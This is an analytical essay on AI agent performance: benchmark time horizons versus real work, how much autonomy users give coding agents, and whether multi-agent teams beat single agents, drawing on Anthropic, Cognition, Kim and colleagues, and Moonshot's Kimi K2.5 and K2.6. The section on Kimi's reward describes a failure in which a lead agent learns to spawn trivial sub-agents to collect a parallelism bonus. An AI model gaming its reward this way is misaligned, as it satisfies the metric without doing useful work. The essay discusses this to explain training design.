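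The choice of model on the benchmark side therefore makes the larger ratios about four times the smaller ones. The smaller ratios are the fairer test of whether benchmarks overstate what a given model can do at work.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of the 12 minutes. Suppose that typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a doubling scale. Fitting METR's logistic curve through the two success rates gives these horizons:

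| Horizon implied by OpenAI's success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

October's 80% horizon is close to Naam's figure. Both 80% horizons are far below the shortest tasks in the data, which take two hours, so they are much less certain than the 50% horizons. The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam argues that real-world horizons are growing far more slowly than forecasts predicted. The 80% figures support this much better than the 50% figures do.

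The success threshold also explains part of the gap in level. If OpenAI's horizon is 12 minutes at 80% success, Naam's ratio of 33 gives a benchmark prediction of 6.6 hours for the same model. METR's original 50% horizons were four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so the prediction at 50% success would be 26 to 40 hours. That is 12 to 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours at 50%, so comparing at the 50% threshold removes roughly half of the original gap.

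Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete as requested, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. Naam lists this among the objections in an addendum. Such tasks have a large effect on the horizon at a high success threshold. If a tenth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 26 minutes on the others, instead of 16. If a fifth were impossible, it would be 44 minutes. No published figure gives the true share, but even a modest one would shrink the gap considerably.

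Familiarity with the project could explain even more of the gap. METR bases its horizons on how long tasks take people who are new to them. In Kwa and colleagues' comparison on METR's own software, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers. If OpenAI instead estimated times for researchers who know the project, its 2.2 hours would correspond to about 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale, which overlaps with the 26 to 40 hours that the benchmarks predict. Much of the gap may therefore come from measuring human time in two different ways. But this adjustment relies on a few software problems and an assumption about whose time OpenAI estimated, so it can't show that the gap isn't real.

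The effect of grading is harder to quantify. METR counts a run as successful if it passes an automatic scorer, while OpenAI's main figures require success without human intervention. If a researcher steps in to change the request, the run no longer counts as an unaided success, even if the agent made no mistake. On the other hand, OpenAI's September method left out uncertain outcomes. If agents do worse on work that is hard to judge, OpenAI's success rates are too high and the true gap is larger. Epoch's results suggest this could matter, since useful work can still fall well short of what an employer would accept.

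The choice of tasks also makes benchmark results look better than results on real work. Naam argues that tests with automatic scoring select for clear-cut problems, and this selection can matter a lot, since results at OpenAI vary widely between kinds of work. Converting a general index into a software horizon adds another error. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that the model scored 166 on the ECI overall, 170 on its mathematics version and 164 on its software version. Converting the overall score would therefore somewhat overstate this model's ability at software work, which is most of what OpenAI's agents do.

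These explanations overlap, so multiplying their effects would overcorrect. Together they could plausibly account for most of the 33-fold gap without any error in METR's measurements. Naam is still right that employers will expect far too much if they read a horizon of many hours as the length of job an agent can reliably take over. This is because employers sometimes make flawed requests, usually need an agent to succeed more than half the time, and have staff who know the context.

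### How long people let agents run

In everyday use, people also decide how much of an agent's ability to draw on. Most stretches of work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were short in early 2026, but Anthropic found that the longest had grown smoothly over the preceding months, without jumps when new models came out. If ability alone determined their length, each new model should have produced a jump. Users' growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements probably contributed to the growth. The longest stretches became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new users arrived and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

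People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than beginners, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. They seem to watch for problems instead of approving each action. They may also have attempted harder tasks, which would need more correction.

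Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interruptions had little to do with failure. Users already had enough help to continue alone in 7% of cases, wanted to take the next step themselves in another 7%, and changed the requirements in 5%. This supports the suspicion that a measure of unaided success counts some satisfactory sessions as failures.

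Agents stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted them. They asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops, the agent offered a choice between approaches. Stopping to ask shortens the measured run, but it can prevent hours of work based on a misunderstanding. Someone also has to answer the questions, which is harder when one person is running several agents.

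Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more independence than people give them. These figures are consistent with that, but Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and employees of an AI company know its tools unusually well. Epoch's rejected work is a reason to be cautious about giving agents more independence outside programming, where a user can't run a test to check whether the agent has gone wrong.

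More recent figures show heavier use, but they don't include a newer estimate of the length of a single stretch. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, based on a study of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. By October, OpenAI's researchers were averaging more than 40 hours of agent time a day by running agents in parallel.

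Humans were also less involved in harder tasks. They had some involvement in 87% of the actions that outside developers' agents took through Anthropic's API on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes less feasible as the number of steps grows.

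## Anthropic's research system and the dispute over splitting work among agents

A person who runs several agents at once has to divide up the work, answer the agents' questions and combine what they produce. In June 2025 Anthropic described how its research product gives these jobs to another agent. A day earlier Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had advised developers not to build such systems. Each company was drawing on its own products, which did very different work. That December, researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compared teams of agents with single agents under controlled conditions and found that teams did much better on one kind of task and much worse on another.

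### One query, from plan to citations

Anthropic's system is suited to tasks such as finding all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The lead agent first plans its approach and saves the plan to a memory outside its context window, because the software truncates the context once it passes 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost.

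The lead agent then splits the question into tasks and starts a sub-agent for each. Each sub-agent searches the web in its own context window, assesses each result and uses what it learns to choose the next search. It then returns a summary. The lead agent combines the findings. If it decides something is missing, it changes its plan or starts more sub-agents. Once it has enough information, it passes the report and the documents to a citation agent, which finds the passages that support the report's claims.

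The lead agent usually starts three to five sub-agents together, and each can run several searches at once. Anthropic reports that running both the sub-agents and their searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. However, the lead agent waits for every sub-agent in a batch to finish before it continues, so one slow search can delay the whole system. While it waits, the lead agent can't redirect the sub-agents, and they can't coordinate with each other.

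Early versions of the system started 50 sub-agents for simple questions or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. When the lead agent told its sub-agents to research the semiconductor shortage without giving more detail, one studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic therefore taught the lead agent to give each sub-agent an objective, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

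Anthropic also wrote rules for how many agents and tool calls to use. Finding a simple fact takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison might take two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might use more than ten sub-agents. People therefore supplied much of the system's judgment about when to add agents.

### What the numbers compare

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 20 points to 38 or from 50 to 95. The team had more context windows than the single agent, and almost certainly used more searches and tokens. These differences could have contributed to the gain, but better models could not, because Sonnet 4 is weaker than Opus 4.

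In Anthropic's usage data, single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses roughly four times as many as a single agent. To test whether dividing the work helps in itself, Anthropic would have had to let the single agent use as many tokens as the multi-agent system.

Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems succeed "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". It doesn't claim that the division of labour is the main reason. Its evidence is the correlation between token use and scores on a search test called BrowseComp. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in scores, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised that to 95%.

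The 80% figure depends on how widely each factor happened to vary, and it doesn't measure how much of a team's advantage comes from tokens. If Anthropic had compared very different models using similar numbers of tokens, the choice of model would have explained much more of the variation in results. Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 produced a larger improvement than doubling the token budget on Sonnet 3.7.

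A single agent can also use only a limited number of tokens well. In the blog post *Anthropic*, Willison, a programmer who was sceptical until he read the company's account, writes that the main benefit of splitting the work is getting around the 200,000-token window. This fits the S&P 500 question, which requires a lot of reading that can be discarded once the names are on the list. But compaction or a series of fresh sessions would also make room for more reading, and the 90.2% figure doesn't show whether a single agent using either would have done as well.

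Anthropic warned that teams of agents work poorly on tasks where all the agents need the same context or the parts depend heavily on one another. It added that most coding offers fewer opportunities for parallel work than research does.

### Cognition's case for a single agent

Cognition's business was coding, and its objection concerns those dependencies. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) bases the argument on two principles. The first is that agents should share their full records, because a message describing a subtask leaves out too much. The second is that every action involves unstated decisions, so agents that can't see each other's actions will make conflicting decisions.

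The post's example is a request to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The lead agent asks one sub-agent for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that can move up and down. The first misunderstands and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. The lead agent then has to combine the two mismatched pieces.

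Giving both sub-agents the user's original request would help but might not be enough. In real use, a request often develops over a long conversation, and the lead agent may have examined files before deciding how to divide the job. Any detail from the conversation or the files could affect what a sub-agent should build.

Suppose each sub-agent receives the full record up to the split. Both know which game they are copying, but each still has to choose a drawing style, scale, speed and many smaller details without seeing the other's choices. If the game depends on ten such choices, and the two sub-agents agree on each one 90% of the time, they will agree on all ten only about 35% of the time. A single agent avoids most of these conflicts because the finished background is in its context when it starts on the bird.

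Yan therefore recommends one agent that works through the job in order. For very long jobs, a second model summarizes the earlier work, and Cognition had trained a small model for this. But a summary can omit an important decision, just as a message to a sub-agent can, and Yan concedes that even this design eventually reaches a limit.

The lead agent could settle the style, scale and speed before it divides the work, as a human manager would. That should work for a small game, but on a large project the agent would have to foresee which choices will matter, and many of them only become apparent once someone starts writing the code. Yan also considered letting the sub-agents talk to each other, but judged that with the agents of 2025 this would not be much more reliable than using a single agent. The post includes no measurements, so its argument rests on the example and Cognition's experience.

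The two companies disagreed less than the title *Don't Build Multi-Agents* suggests. Anthropic's sub-agents gathered information, whereas the sub-agents in Yan's example wrote parts of a program. Sub-agents that only read can also make conflicting assumptions, as happened with the semiconductor shortage, but the lead agent can discard a poor summary and request another search. Conflicting assumptions in code are harder to fix, because someone has to find them and rewrite the code that depends on them. Yan pointed out that at the time Anthropic's Claude Code used sub-agents mostly to answer questions and never ran them in parallel with the main agent.

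### A controlled comparison of five designs

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of how agents are organised by keeping the instructions and tools the same throughout. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each organised in five ways, on four benchmarks, for a total of 180 configurations. A later version added two benchmarks and brought the total to 260.

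The simplest of the five designs is a single agent. In the independent design, several agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. The centralised design, much like Anthropic's system, has a lead agent that assigns tasks to sub-agents and reviews their work over several rounds. In the decentralised design, agents debate as equals until they reach a consensus. The hybrid design has a lead agent but also lets the sub-agents message each other.

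The table shows average success rates for three of the designs.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Lead agent with sub-agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (work of a junior financial analyst) | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information across websites) | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Workbench (common office tasks) | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in public software) | 52% | 51% | 44% |
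| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 57% | 28% | 17% |

On Finance-Agent, centralised teams did 81% better than single agents, and every other kind of team did at least 57% better. The work divides easily. In one case, the first sub-agent studied regulation and news, the second read company filings, and the third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent studied the same subjects one after another and covered each thinly.

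On PlanCraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent crafts a stone wall in three steps: it looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one sub-agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Delegating the first two jobs was pointless, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can already see the inventory. The team used up its budget on messages.

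These two results support both companies, each for the kind of task it was describing. Most of the other differences were small, and using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3% across all six benchmarks and four team designs. The benchmark closest to Cognition's work is SWE-bench Verified, where every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent. But this is weak support for Yan, because each configuration attempted only 20 of the benchmark's problems, so each score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

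The gain on Finance-Agent also seems to show that dividing the work can help without extra tokens, which Anthropic's figures could not show, but part of the gain may still come from using more tokens. Kim and colleagues matched the tokens used for reasoning, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. However, they also report that centralised teams had about a third as many successes per thousand tokens as single agents, with nearly the same overall success rate. This implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens in total, so the matching evidently didn't cover all of them.

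### How errors spread

In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary of the study for a general audience, Kim and Liu (2026) write that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams. They attribute the difference to the lead agent's review, which catches mistakes before they reach the final answer.

The 17.2 figure is an estimate, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work independent agents' failures to coordinate caused. On the original four benchmarks, single agents failed on 53% of tasks, centralised teams on 54% and independent agents on 63%. Independent agents therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, not 17 times. This measure also had no significant effect on success once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams, such as their efficiency.

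The independent teams' last step only joined the agents' answers together, so a wrong answer from any agent went straight into the result. A team that used a verifier to choose the best answer, or even took a vote, would probably do better. The experiment is good evidence against combining unchecked work, but weak evidence about parallel attempts in general.

A breakdown of the errors partly addresses Yan's worry about lost context. Single agents failed to refer back to established information at a rate of 16% to 25%. The rate was 8% in centralised teams, apparently because the lead agent pulled the relevant facts together. Failures specific to teams, such as misread messages or two agents taking the same job, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in the hybrid design, which had the most complicated communication rules.

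### When to add agents, and how many

Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb from these results, that a team is likely to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The better the single agent, the less a team can add to offset the overhead of coordination. On the two benchmarks they added later, the rule was correct for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

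They call this their most robust finding, but their own checks are less supportive. Under the strictest check, which accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark, the link between strong single agents and smaller gains from teams is no longer significant. The only result that remains significant is that success rates are higher on benchmarks where single agents do well. PlanCraft and Finance-Agent are on the expected sides of the threshold, but they also differ in how easily the work divides, and with six benchmarks it is hard to separate the two explanations.

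The same caution applies to the formula they fitted to predict which design will do best. It picked the right one in 87% of the configurations they had held back, compared with 20% for a random choice. But those configurations came from benchmarks also used to fit the formula, and predicting success rates on a new kind of task proved much harder.

Larger teams also spend more of their effort on coordination. Kim and colleagues found that the total number of turns, in which an agent reasons and responds, grew faster than the number of agents:

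T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Here T is the number of turns and n the number of agents. The formula gives about 36 turns for a team of four and 157 for a team of ten. If 4,800 tokens had to cover all the turns, each turn would get about 130 tokens in the smaller team and about 30, barely a sentence or two, in the larger one. Kim and colleagues conclude that each agent's reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents.

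That limit applies to a small fixed budget, and even then it isn't strict. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. A newer study of agent teams that build web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. This measures token use, not the quality of the applications, and total token use kept rising as the teams grew.

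The small budget is also the main reason not to apply the study directly to long-running agents. An attempt of 4,800 tokens uses less than 3% of a 200,000-token window, so the single agents never came close to filling it. The experiment therefore did not test the advantage Willison considered most important. It shows the drawbacks of splitting a short job, while Anthropic designed its system for jobs that overflow a context window.

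In one of their smaller experiments, on BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues built centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models. Teams with strong sub-agents and a weak lead agent did better than teams with the opposite arrangement in all three companies' model families. Anthropic had put its stronger model in the lead, which is cheaper when there are many sub-agents but may not give the best results.

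### Fewer specialists, more parallel workers

By late 2026 Anthropic was advising some customers to remove sub-agents. In Anthropic's article *Building agents* (October 2026), Diane Sarkis describes companies where each department had built its own sub-agent, so the system came to resemble the organisation chart. One company had a dozen specialist sub-agents behind a single customer service, which slowed replies and made their style hard to keep consistent.

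Anthropic recommends folding such specialists into one agent with "skills", packages of instructions that the agent loads only when needed. In several companies, this design often gave better results than a team of sub-agents or one enormous prompt, and often at lower cost. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, a German report on the article, adds that one customer measured roughly twice the speed of its previous multi-agent system. According to the report, Anthropic found that in the old designs details were lost at each handover, departments wrote contradictory rules, and each department tested its own part while nobody measured the overall result.

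This evidence comes from unnamed customers whom Anthropic chose to describe, so it can't show how often the change helps. The explanation is still plausible, because much of the removed structure sorted requests into categories or planned fixed steps, which newer models could do without help. Lyu and colleagues similarly found that in coding, sub-agents added only 2 points to a newer model's results.

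The advice doesn't reverse Anthropic's 2025 position. It still recommends sub-agents when a crowded context measurably harms a single agent's work, when several tasks can run in parallel and their contexts aren't needed afterwards, or when one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions. Searching for the board members of dozens of companies meets the second condition, but a permanent sub-agent for invoices usually doesn't. For programmers, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) suggests giving sub-agents side tasks that would otherwise fill the main agent's context, such as tracing how an existing service checks users' identities.

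Cognition moved in the other direction. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reported in April that some teams of agents now worked well in Cognition's products, mostly those in which one agent does all the writing and the others advise it. The clearest example is an agent that reviews Devin's code before a person sees it. It finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe.

The reviewer works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code, which is hard to reconcile with Yan's first principle of 2025. Yan argues that an agent makes worse decisions as its context fills up, and that a reviewer without the original instructions is freer to question them. The agent that wrote the code then uses what it knows about the user's wishes to decide which criticisms to accept. Full context therefore seems to matter most for the agent that makes the final decisions.

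Cognition also tried letting a small, fast model consult a larger one on difficult points. The results were disappointing at first because the small model was poor at identifying when to consult the larger one. The approach worked better when two leading models consulted each other and each handled the tasks it did best.

Devin can also split a larger job among "child" Devins and manage their progress. This goes further than a single writer, since the children do parts of the work themselves. Yan still called free networks of agents that negotiate with one another "mostly a distraction". He noted that the famous demonstrations of large teams, such as building a web browser or a C compiler, had a simple test of success that most real software lacks.

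Cognition's marketing was bolder by the autumn. *Do it all with Devin* (2026), its September funding announcement, describes a founding belief that engineers should "delegate execution to swarms of agents". Its product page, *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer*, advertises Devin's ability to split a big task across parallel agents. In November the company launched Devin Bots, which can oversee software projects for days or weeks, according to Shao (2026) in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*.

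Yan described the remaining problems in more detail in April. Managing agents gave child agents overly detailed instructions even when they had little information about the code. They also wrote instructions as if the child agents had information they had never been given. Child agents did not, by default, pass on discoveries that were important to the others, because their training had never required it. Careful prompts helped, but Yan expected training to start solving these problems in the next generation of models, including Cognition's own.

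## Kimi Agent Swarm, a model trained to delegate

Moonshot AI had already begun this kind of training when Yan made that forecast. Its Kimi K2.5 model, released on 27 January 2026, learned to delegate through reinforcement learning, whereas the lead agent in Anthropic's research system followed rules that people had written into its prompt. In a mode called Agent Swarm, K2.5 can start up to 100 sub-agents for one task, and decides how many to start and what each should do.

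### Why a model keeps working alone

A developer can give a model tools for starting sub-agents and explain them in the prompt, but the model may still do all the work itself, one step at a time. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, describes this failure, called "serial collapse", as common even during training.

One likely cause is that the model learned to act as a single agent, choosing one action after another. Delegation can also lower the score at first, because a lead agent with no practice writes vague instructions and its sub-agents return poor results. Suppose a model completes 50% of its tasks when it works alone and 40% when it delegates clumsily. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to work alone, so it never gets the practice that might have raised the 40% to 70%. Prompting a model to delegate doesn't supply that practice, which may be why Cognition's managing agents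 still wrote poor instructions.

Developers can instead write the division of labour into a program themselves, but that program fits only the task they had in mind. According to Moonshot AI, an employee tried this in June 2025 to have Kimi collect stock-market information every day. After writing a hundred lines of a program full of if-else rules, she realised that she was building a multi-agent system by hand.

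### Training the lead agent and freezing the sub-agents

The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) calls the training method parallel-agent reinforcement learning. The lead agent has one tool for creating a sub-agent with a name and a role description, and another for giving that sub-agent a task. Training adjusts only the lead agent. The sub-agents are frozen copies of the model from an earlier stage of training, and their answers are treated as outside information, much like search results.

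Freezing the sub-agents makes credit assignment easier, which means working out whose actions caused a result. Suppose twenty sub-agents each look up one company's revenue, and one reads the figure for the wrong year, making the final table wrong. If training adjusted every agent based on that outcome, it would discourage the nineteen that did their jobs properly. If the lead agent caught and corrected the mistake, this training would reward the sub-agent that made it.

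Because the sub-agents are frozen, only the lead agent's decisions need to be evaluated in training. In Moonshot's method, the lead agent attempts the same task several times, and each score is compared with the average. The same model does the subtasks every time, so differences in score come from how the lead agent delegated and used the answers, or from chance. Much of the chance averages out over many tasks, but the signal is still rough, because one unlucky sub-agent can ruin a well-planned attempt and the final score doesn't show which of the lead agent's decisions mattered.

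Freezing the sub-agents also makes training more stable. If they were learning too, an instruction that had worked before could fail later because the sub-agent receiving it had changed. To save compute, Moonshot started with small models as sub-agents and later switched to larger ones.

The drawback is that this training doesn't teach the sub-agents to collaborate better. The lead agent can learn to ask each sub-agent for findings that matter to the others, but the sub-agents don't learn to recognise which unexpected findings are worth reporting.

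### The reward and the two failures it guards against

The reward for each attempt has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf scores the final result, r_parallel rewards the lead agent for starting sub-agents, and r_finish depends on the share of assigned subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much r_parallel and r_finish count.

The bonus for starting sub-agents counters serial collapse. In the invented case above, a bonus of 0.2 would lift the average reward for clumsy delegation from 0.4 to 0.6, above the 0.5 for working alone. The lead agent would then keep delegating long enough to improve.

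However, the same bonus can teach the lead agent to start dozens of sub-agents without dividing the task in any useful way. Moonshot calls this "spurious parallelism" and uses r_finish to discourage it, since sub-agents are less likely to complete badly defined subtasks. But r_finish can't fully prevent it, because trivial subtasks are easy to complete; fifty sub-agents could all look up the same date and finish successfully. Moonshot therefore lowers both weights to zero over the course of training, so that by the end the lead agent is rewarded only for the final result.

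The training tasks favoured delegation as well. They involved searching many independent sources, following several lines of reasoning, analysing long documents or downloading large numbers of files. A single agent could hardly finish them within its step limit. The prompts did not tell the model to work in parallel. As training went on, accuracy and the average amount of parallel work both rose.

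This is good evidence that the lead agent learned to delegate on tasks that suit delegation. Moonshot says the agent also learned to decide whether to delegate at all, but the published comparisons cover only searching, downloading, reading and long-form writing. None of them resembles PlanCraft, the Minecraft test on which every kind of team in Kim and colleagues' experiments did worse than a single agent.

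In an example from *Kimi K2.5*, a user gave the trained model 32 videos, 24 hours in all, of someone playing the game *Black Myth: Wukong* and asked for a web page with a timeline of events. The lead agent started 32 sub-agents, one for each video, and each saved its analysis to a file. The lead agent read the files, started nine more sub-agents to cut short clips, and built the page. But the lead agent's recorded reasoning refers to a file of instructions that recommended parallel sub-agents for any video of 25 megabytes or more, so at least part of the decision to delegate came from a written rule.

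### Critical steps and Amdahl's law

Moonshot also changed how it measured the length of an attempt. Counting every agent's steps would make a team look as slow as one agent doing the same work in sequence. The researchers instead counted critical steps, the steps on the critical path:

Critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

The run consists of stages, numbered by t. S_main,t is the number of steps the lead agent takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i,t is the number taken by sub-agent i. Each stage lasts as long as its slowest sub-agent, so the formula takes the maximum over the sub-agents and then adds up the stages.

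In an invented job with 20 lookups, nineteen take 12 steps each, one takes 40, and the lead agent needs 10 steps to plan the work and combine the answers. One agent working in sequence takes 228 + 40 + 10 = 278 steps. With a sub-agent for each lookup, all running at once, the critical path is 40 + 10 = 50 steps, a 5.6-fold reduction. The table shows what happens if the lead agent divides the work further, assuming this adds no steps.

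| Invented job with 20 lookups | Total steps | Critical steps | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent in sequence | 278 | 278 | none |
| 20 sub-agents, one per lookup | 278 | 50 | 5.6-fold |
| 39 sub-agents, with each short lookup cut in half | 278 | 50 | 5.6-fold |
| 21 sub-agents, with the long lookup cut in half | 278 | 30 | 9.3-fold |

One extra sub-agent that takes half of the long lookup saves much more time than nineteen that share the short ones, which save none. Training with critical steps therefore rewards the lead agent for finding the slowest part of the task and dividing it when possible.

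Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and n workers divide the rest evenly, then

Speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

As n grows, the speed-up approaches 1/s but can't exceed it. In the invented job, the 50 steps on the critical path are 18% of the total, so sub-agents can make it at most 1/0.18, or 5.6, times as fast, unless the lead agent finds a way to shorten that path.

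Critical steps are an imperfect measure of time, since a quick search and a large download each count as one step. They also leave out most of the total work. A stage with one sub-agent that takes 40 steps counts the same as one with a hundred such sub-agents, although the second does a hundred times as much work. The measure therefore gives the lead agent a reason to shorten the longest part of a job, but no reason to reduce the work in the other parts.

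### Search scores with and without the team

Moonshot compared K2.5 with and without sub-agents on three tests. BrowseComp, which Anthropic also used, tests the ability to find obscure facts. In WideSearch, the agent collects a large set of facts, and the score combines how many of those facts are correct with how many of the required facts it found. Moonshot built the third test itself, with tasks such as reading more than 100 documents or writing more than 100,000 words.

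| Test | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, no context management | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| BrowseComp, history discarded when the context fills | 74.9 | – |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's in-house test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

A single agent can achieve about 80% of the BrowseComp gain that *Kimi K2.5* attributes to its team of agents. The paper compares the team's score of 78.4 with a single agent's 60.6, but the single agent failed any task that outgrew its context window of 256,000 tokens. When it could simply discard its accumulated history and continue, it scored 74.9, which is 3.5 points below the team. Each score comes from one run of the test, so even that difference is uncertain.

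This result helps separate two of the explanations for why teams do better: having more room to keep working, and dividing the labour. On BrowseComp, most of K2.5's gain seems to come from the extra room, which a single agent can also get. Willison had guessed that this extra room was the main benefit of Anthropic's system. Moonshot describes the swarm as a form of context management, and reports that it was more accurate than the agent that discarded its history and used substantially fewer critical steps.

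The 6.3-point gain on WideSearch may have the same cause, because Moonshot also counted single-agent runs that overflowed the window as failures on that test. It didn't publish a WideSearch score for K2.5 working alone with its context managed. The largest gain apart from BrowseComp's was 16.7 points on the in-house test, whose tasks Moonshot designed to reward parallel work. That result shows what the system can do under favourable conditions, but it is weak evidence of how the system performs on ordinary tasks.

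None of these comparisons controls for the amount of computing used. On BrowseComp, the lead agent could take at most 15 steps but each sub-agent could take up to 100, so a lead agent and ten sub-agents together could take more than a thousand. Moonshot did not publish how many tokens either setup used, so the scores can't show whether a single agent with the same token budget would have caught up, as one did in Lyu and colleagues' coding experiments.

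### Faster, but at a higher price

The evidence for speed is stronger. On WideSearch, Moonshot measured how long each setup needed to reach a given score. The team was 3 times as fast as the single agent at a target of 30% and 4.5 times as fast at 70%. *Kimi K2.5* describes this as a saving in execution time, but the launch post describes it as a reduction in critical steps that cuts clock time by up to a factor of 4.5. The post also reports an 80% cut in running time in internal tests, which would be a fivefold speedup, but doesn't describe the tasks.

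The saving probably grows with the target because a higher score requires more items, and the team can collect many of them at once. Moonshot calls the team's running time nearly constant, but it more than doubled, from about 0.6 to 1.6 units, as the target went from 30% to 70%. The single agent's time rose from about 1.8 to more than 7 units over the same range.

A 4.5-fold speedup is also modest for a system that can use 100 sub-agents. If K2.5 used all 100 and the total work stayed the same, Amdahl's law implies that about 21% of the work had to happen in sequence. With 300 sub-agents, the speedup on the same job would be only 4.6-fold. Extra sub-agents help more on a job with more parts that can run in parallel, such as one with three times as many companies to look up.

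Tasks with longer chains of reasoning should benefit less. On a help page, Moonshot AI reports another BrowseComp result, in which the team of agents cut critical steps by about 40% (a 1.7-fold saving) and raised accuracy from 15.9% to 33.3%. Both scores are far below those in the technical report, so they must come from a different model or setup, which the page doesn't identify. Still, one would expect a smaller saving on obscure questions, because an agent often has to find one clue before it knows what to look for next.

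According to the same page, swarm tasks consume "significantly more credits" than ordinary agent tasks. This doesn't prove that a swarm uses more computing for the same job, because credits are a price rather than a count of tokens, and people may give the swarm bigger jobs. In principle a swarm could use less, because a single agent's record grows with every step and the model has to process all of it each time, while each sub-agent works from a short record. But sub-agents also need instructions, may repeat each other's searches, and send back reports that the lead agent has to read. The higher credit use suggests that this extra work usually outweighs any savings, so users who choose the swarm are mostly paying to get the result sooner.

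### From 100 sub-agents to 300

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, published in April 2026, announced an increase from 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. At those limits, the average steps per sub-agent fall slightly, from 15 to 13, so the new version spreads work across more sub-agents rather than giving each one a longer job. One of Moonshot's showcase tasks is finding the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. The February version used 100 sub-agents for it, and a later version used 300. Moonshot gives no accuracy or running time for either, so it isn't clear what the extra 200 sub-agents added.

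On BrowseComp, K2.6 scored 83.2 alone, discarding its history when necessary, and 86.3 with sub-agents. This 3.1-point gain is close to K2.5's 3.5, despite the higher limit on team size. Comparing errors is fairer because scores near the top are harder to raise. Using sub-agents reduced errors by 18% with K2.6 and 14% with K2.5, a small difference given that these are single runs.

On two search benchmarks, upgrading the model helped more than adding sub-agents. K2.6 alone beat K2.5 with sub-agents by 4.8 points on BrowseComp. On WideSearch it scored 80.8 alone, compared with 79.0 for K2.5 with sub-agents, though this time the single agent could drop old search results when its context filled up. A developer who built a complicated team of K2.5 agents in January could have had better search results from a single K2.6 agent by the end of April.

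Moonshot's examples also include long jobs for a single agent. In one, K2.6 worked for more than 12 hours and made over 4,000 tool calls to speed up a program that runs a small language model on a Mac. Over 14 iterations, it raised the program's output from about 15 to 193 tokens per second. That is as many actions as the largest swarm can take, but 300 sub-agents could not have done the iterations in parallel because each one depended on measurements from the one before.

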